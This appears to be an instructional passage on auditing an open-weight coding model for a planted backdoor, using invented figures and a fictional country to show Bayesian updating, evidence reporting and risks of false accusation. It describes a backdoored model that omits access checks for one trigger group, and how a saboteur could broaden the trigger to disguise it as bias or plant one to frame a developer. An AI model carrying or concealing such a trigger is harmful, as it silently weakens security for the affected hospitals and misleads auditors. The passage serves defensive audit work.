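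Suppose an open-weight coding model more often leaves out an access check when its customer is a hospital in Norland, an imaginary country. The vendor has no policy on Norland, which leaves planting, a side effect of training and inherited bias. From experience with similar cases, the auditor starts with probabilities of 2, 58 and 40 percent, and then learns three things:

1. The gap is absent from the base model and appears after post-training.
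2. Norland's hospitals set it off, but its banks and other countries' hospitals don't.
3. The change log shows that one account added 300 examples of flawed code for Norland's hospitals overnight, skipped the review and labelled them "formatting fixes".

For each finding, the auditor estimates how likely it would be under each explanation, given the earlier findings. The auditor then multiplies each explanation's current probability by that estimate and divides by the sum of the three products to get its new probability. In the first update, the product for planting is 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014. The three products add up to 0.576, so the new probability of planting is 0.014 / 0.576, or 2.4 percent.

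| Invented figures | Planted | Side effect | Inherited bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 2% | 58% | 40% |
| Chance of finding 1 | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| Probability after finding 1 | 2.4% | 90.6% | 6.9% |
| Chance of finding 2 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability after finding 2 | 13.0% | 80.8% | 6.2% |
| Chance of finding 3 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Probability after finding 3 | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

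The log changes the result most. On its own, it would raise the probability of planting from 2 to 86 percent, while the two findings from testing the model raise it only to 13 percent. The comparison with the base model hardly changes that probability, but it nearly rules out inherited bias as the explanation.

The 0.1 percent estimate most needs checking. A trigger this narrow must have a narrow cause, so even an innocent explanation would probably involve a batch of examples about Norland's hospitals. For example, an engineer might have copied them from a customer's old software. If such an accident would leave a log like this 2 percent of the time, the probability of planting falls from 98 to 69 percent. The auditor should therefore find out where the 300 examples came from before naming anyone. Even a 98 percent probability that somebody planted the behaviour would not show that the account's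 owner did it or that the company knew.

### Deniable payloads and false accusations

A careful saboteur could have made the Norland case much harder by making the trigger cover every customer in the country. It would then have looked like an ordinary prejudice, and the auditor would not have had the second finding. Without the log as well, the auditor would have estimated the probability of planting at about 2 percent and wrongly reported a side effect as the likely cause, despite making no mistake in the analysis.

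Disguising a backdoor as an accident creates risks for the saboteur. A broad trigger affects more customers, so somebody is more likely to notice the flaw, and other attackers can find and use a flaw that looks accidental. Making the payload look innocent also doesn't hide how the examples got into the data. Customers can therefore require, in the contract, that the developer keep its training data and change logs and open them to an auditor if tests find an unexplained gap. A developer that refused would be in breach, whether or not anyone could prove sabotage. Without such a contract, a refusal is weak evidence of sabotage, since developers often withhold training data for commercial reasons.

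Somebody could also plant a backdoor to frame the developer. Anyone can download a Chinese model, train it to write weak code for Tibetan customers and upload the result under a similar name. The forger might choose this behaviour because it appears to serve Beijing. Comparing the file with the developer's original would expose the forgery. An insider who planted the same behaviour to discredit the company would be harder to catch, which is another reason not to infer the culprit from whom the behaviour seems to serve.

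Before publishing, the auditor should have an independent team repeat the main comparison, and should give the developer the prompts and time to respond. The developer may have evidence of an innocent explanation, such as a data supplier's invoice or an older version of the same examples.

### How to report the findings

A reader can easily take strong evidence that a flaw exists for equally strong evidence that somebody planted it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separates similar claims about models that mislead people: a misleading output doesn't show that the model has a strategy of deception, and such a strategy needn't have originated in the model. An audit report can keep its claims apart by giving behaviour, origin and intent a separate statement and confidence level. For the Norland case, before anyone has seen the change log, it might read:

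| Subject | Statement (invented figures) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model omitted an access check in 41% of 600 apps for Norland's hospitals and 28% of 600 apps for hospitals elsewhere. | High: the gap is almost five standard errors, and a second team repeated it |
| Origin | The behaviour is in the published weights and entered during post-training. | Fairly high: the base model shows no gap |
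| Intent | Not established. A side effect is the most likely cause, at about 81%; planting is at about 13%. | Low: the developer hasn't released its training records |

When reporting on intent, the auditor should state which evidence would change the conclusion, in this case the change log and the source of the training examples. The auditor should also give the starting probabilities, so that a reader who disagrees with them can redo the calculation. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer, but the headline should not then contain the word "backdoor".

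The recommended remedy should depend only on the first statement. Norland's hospitals can check every app the model has already written for them, add the missing access checks, and review its new code before using it. Other customers can run the same test with their own names.
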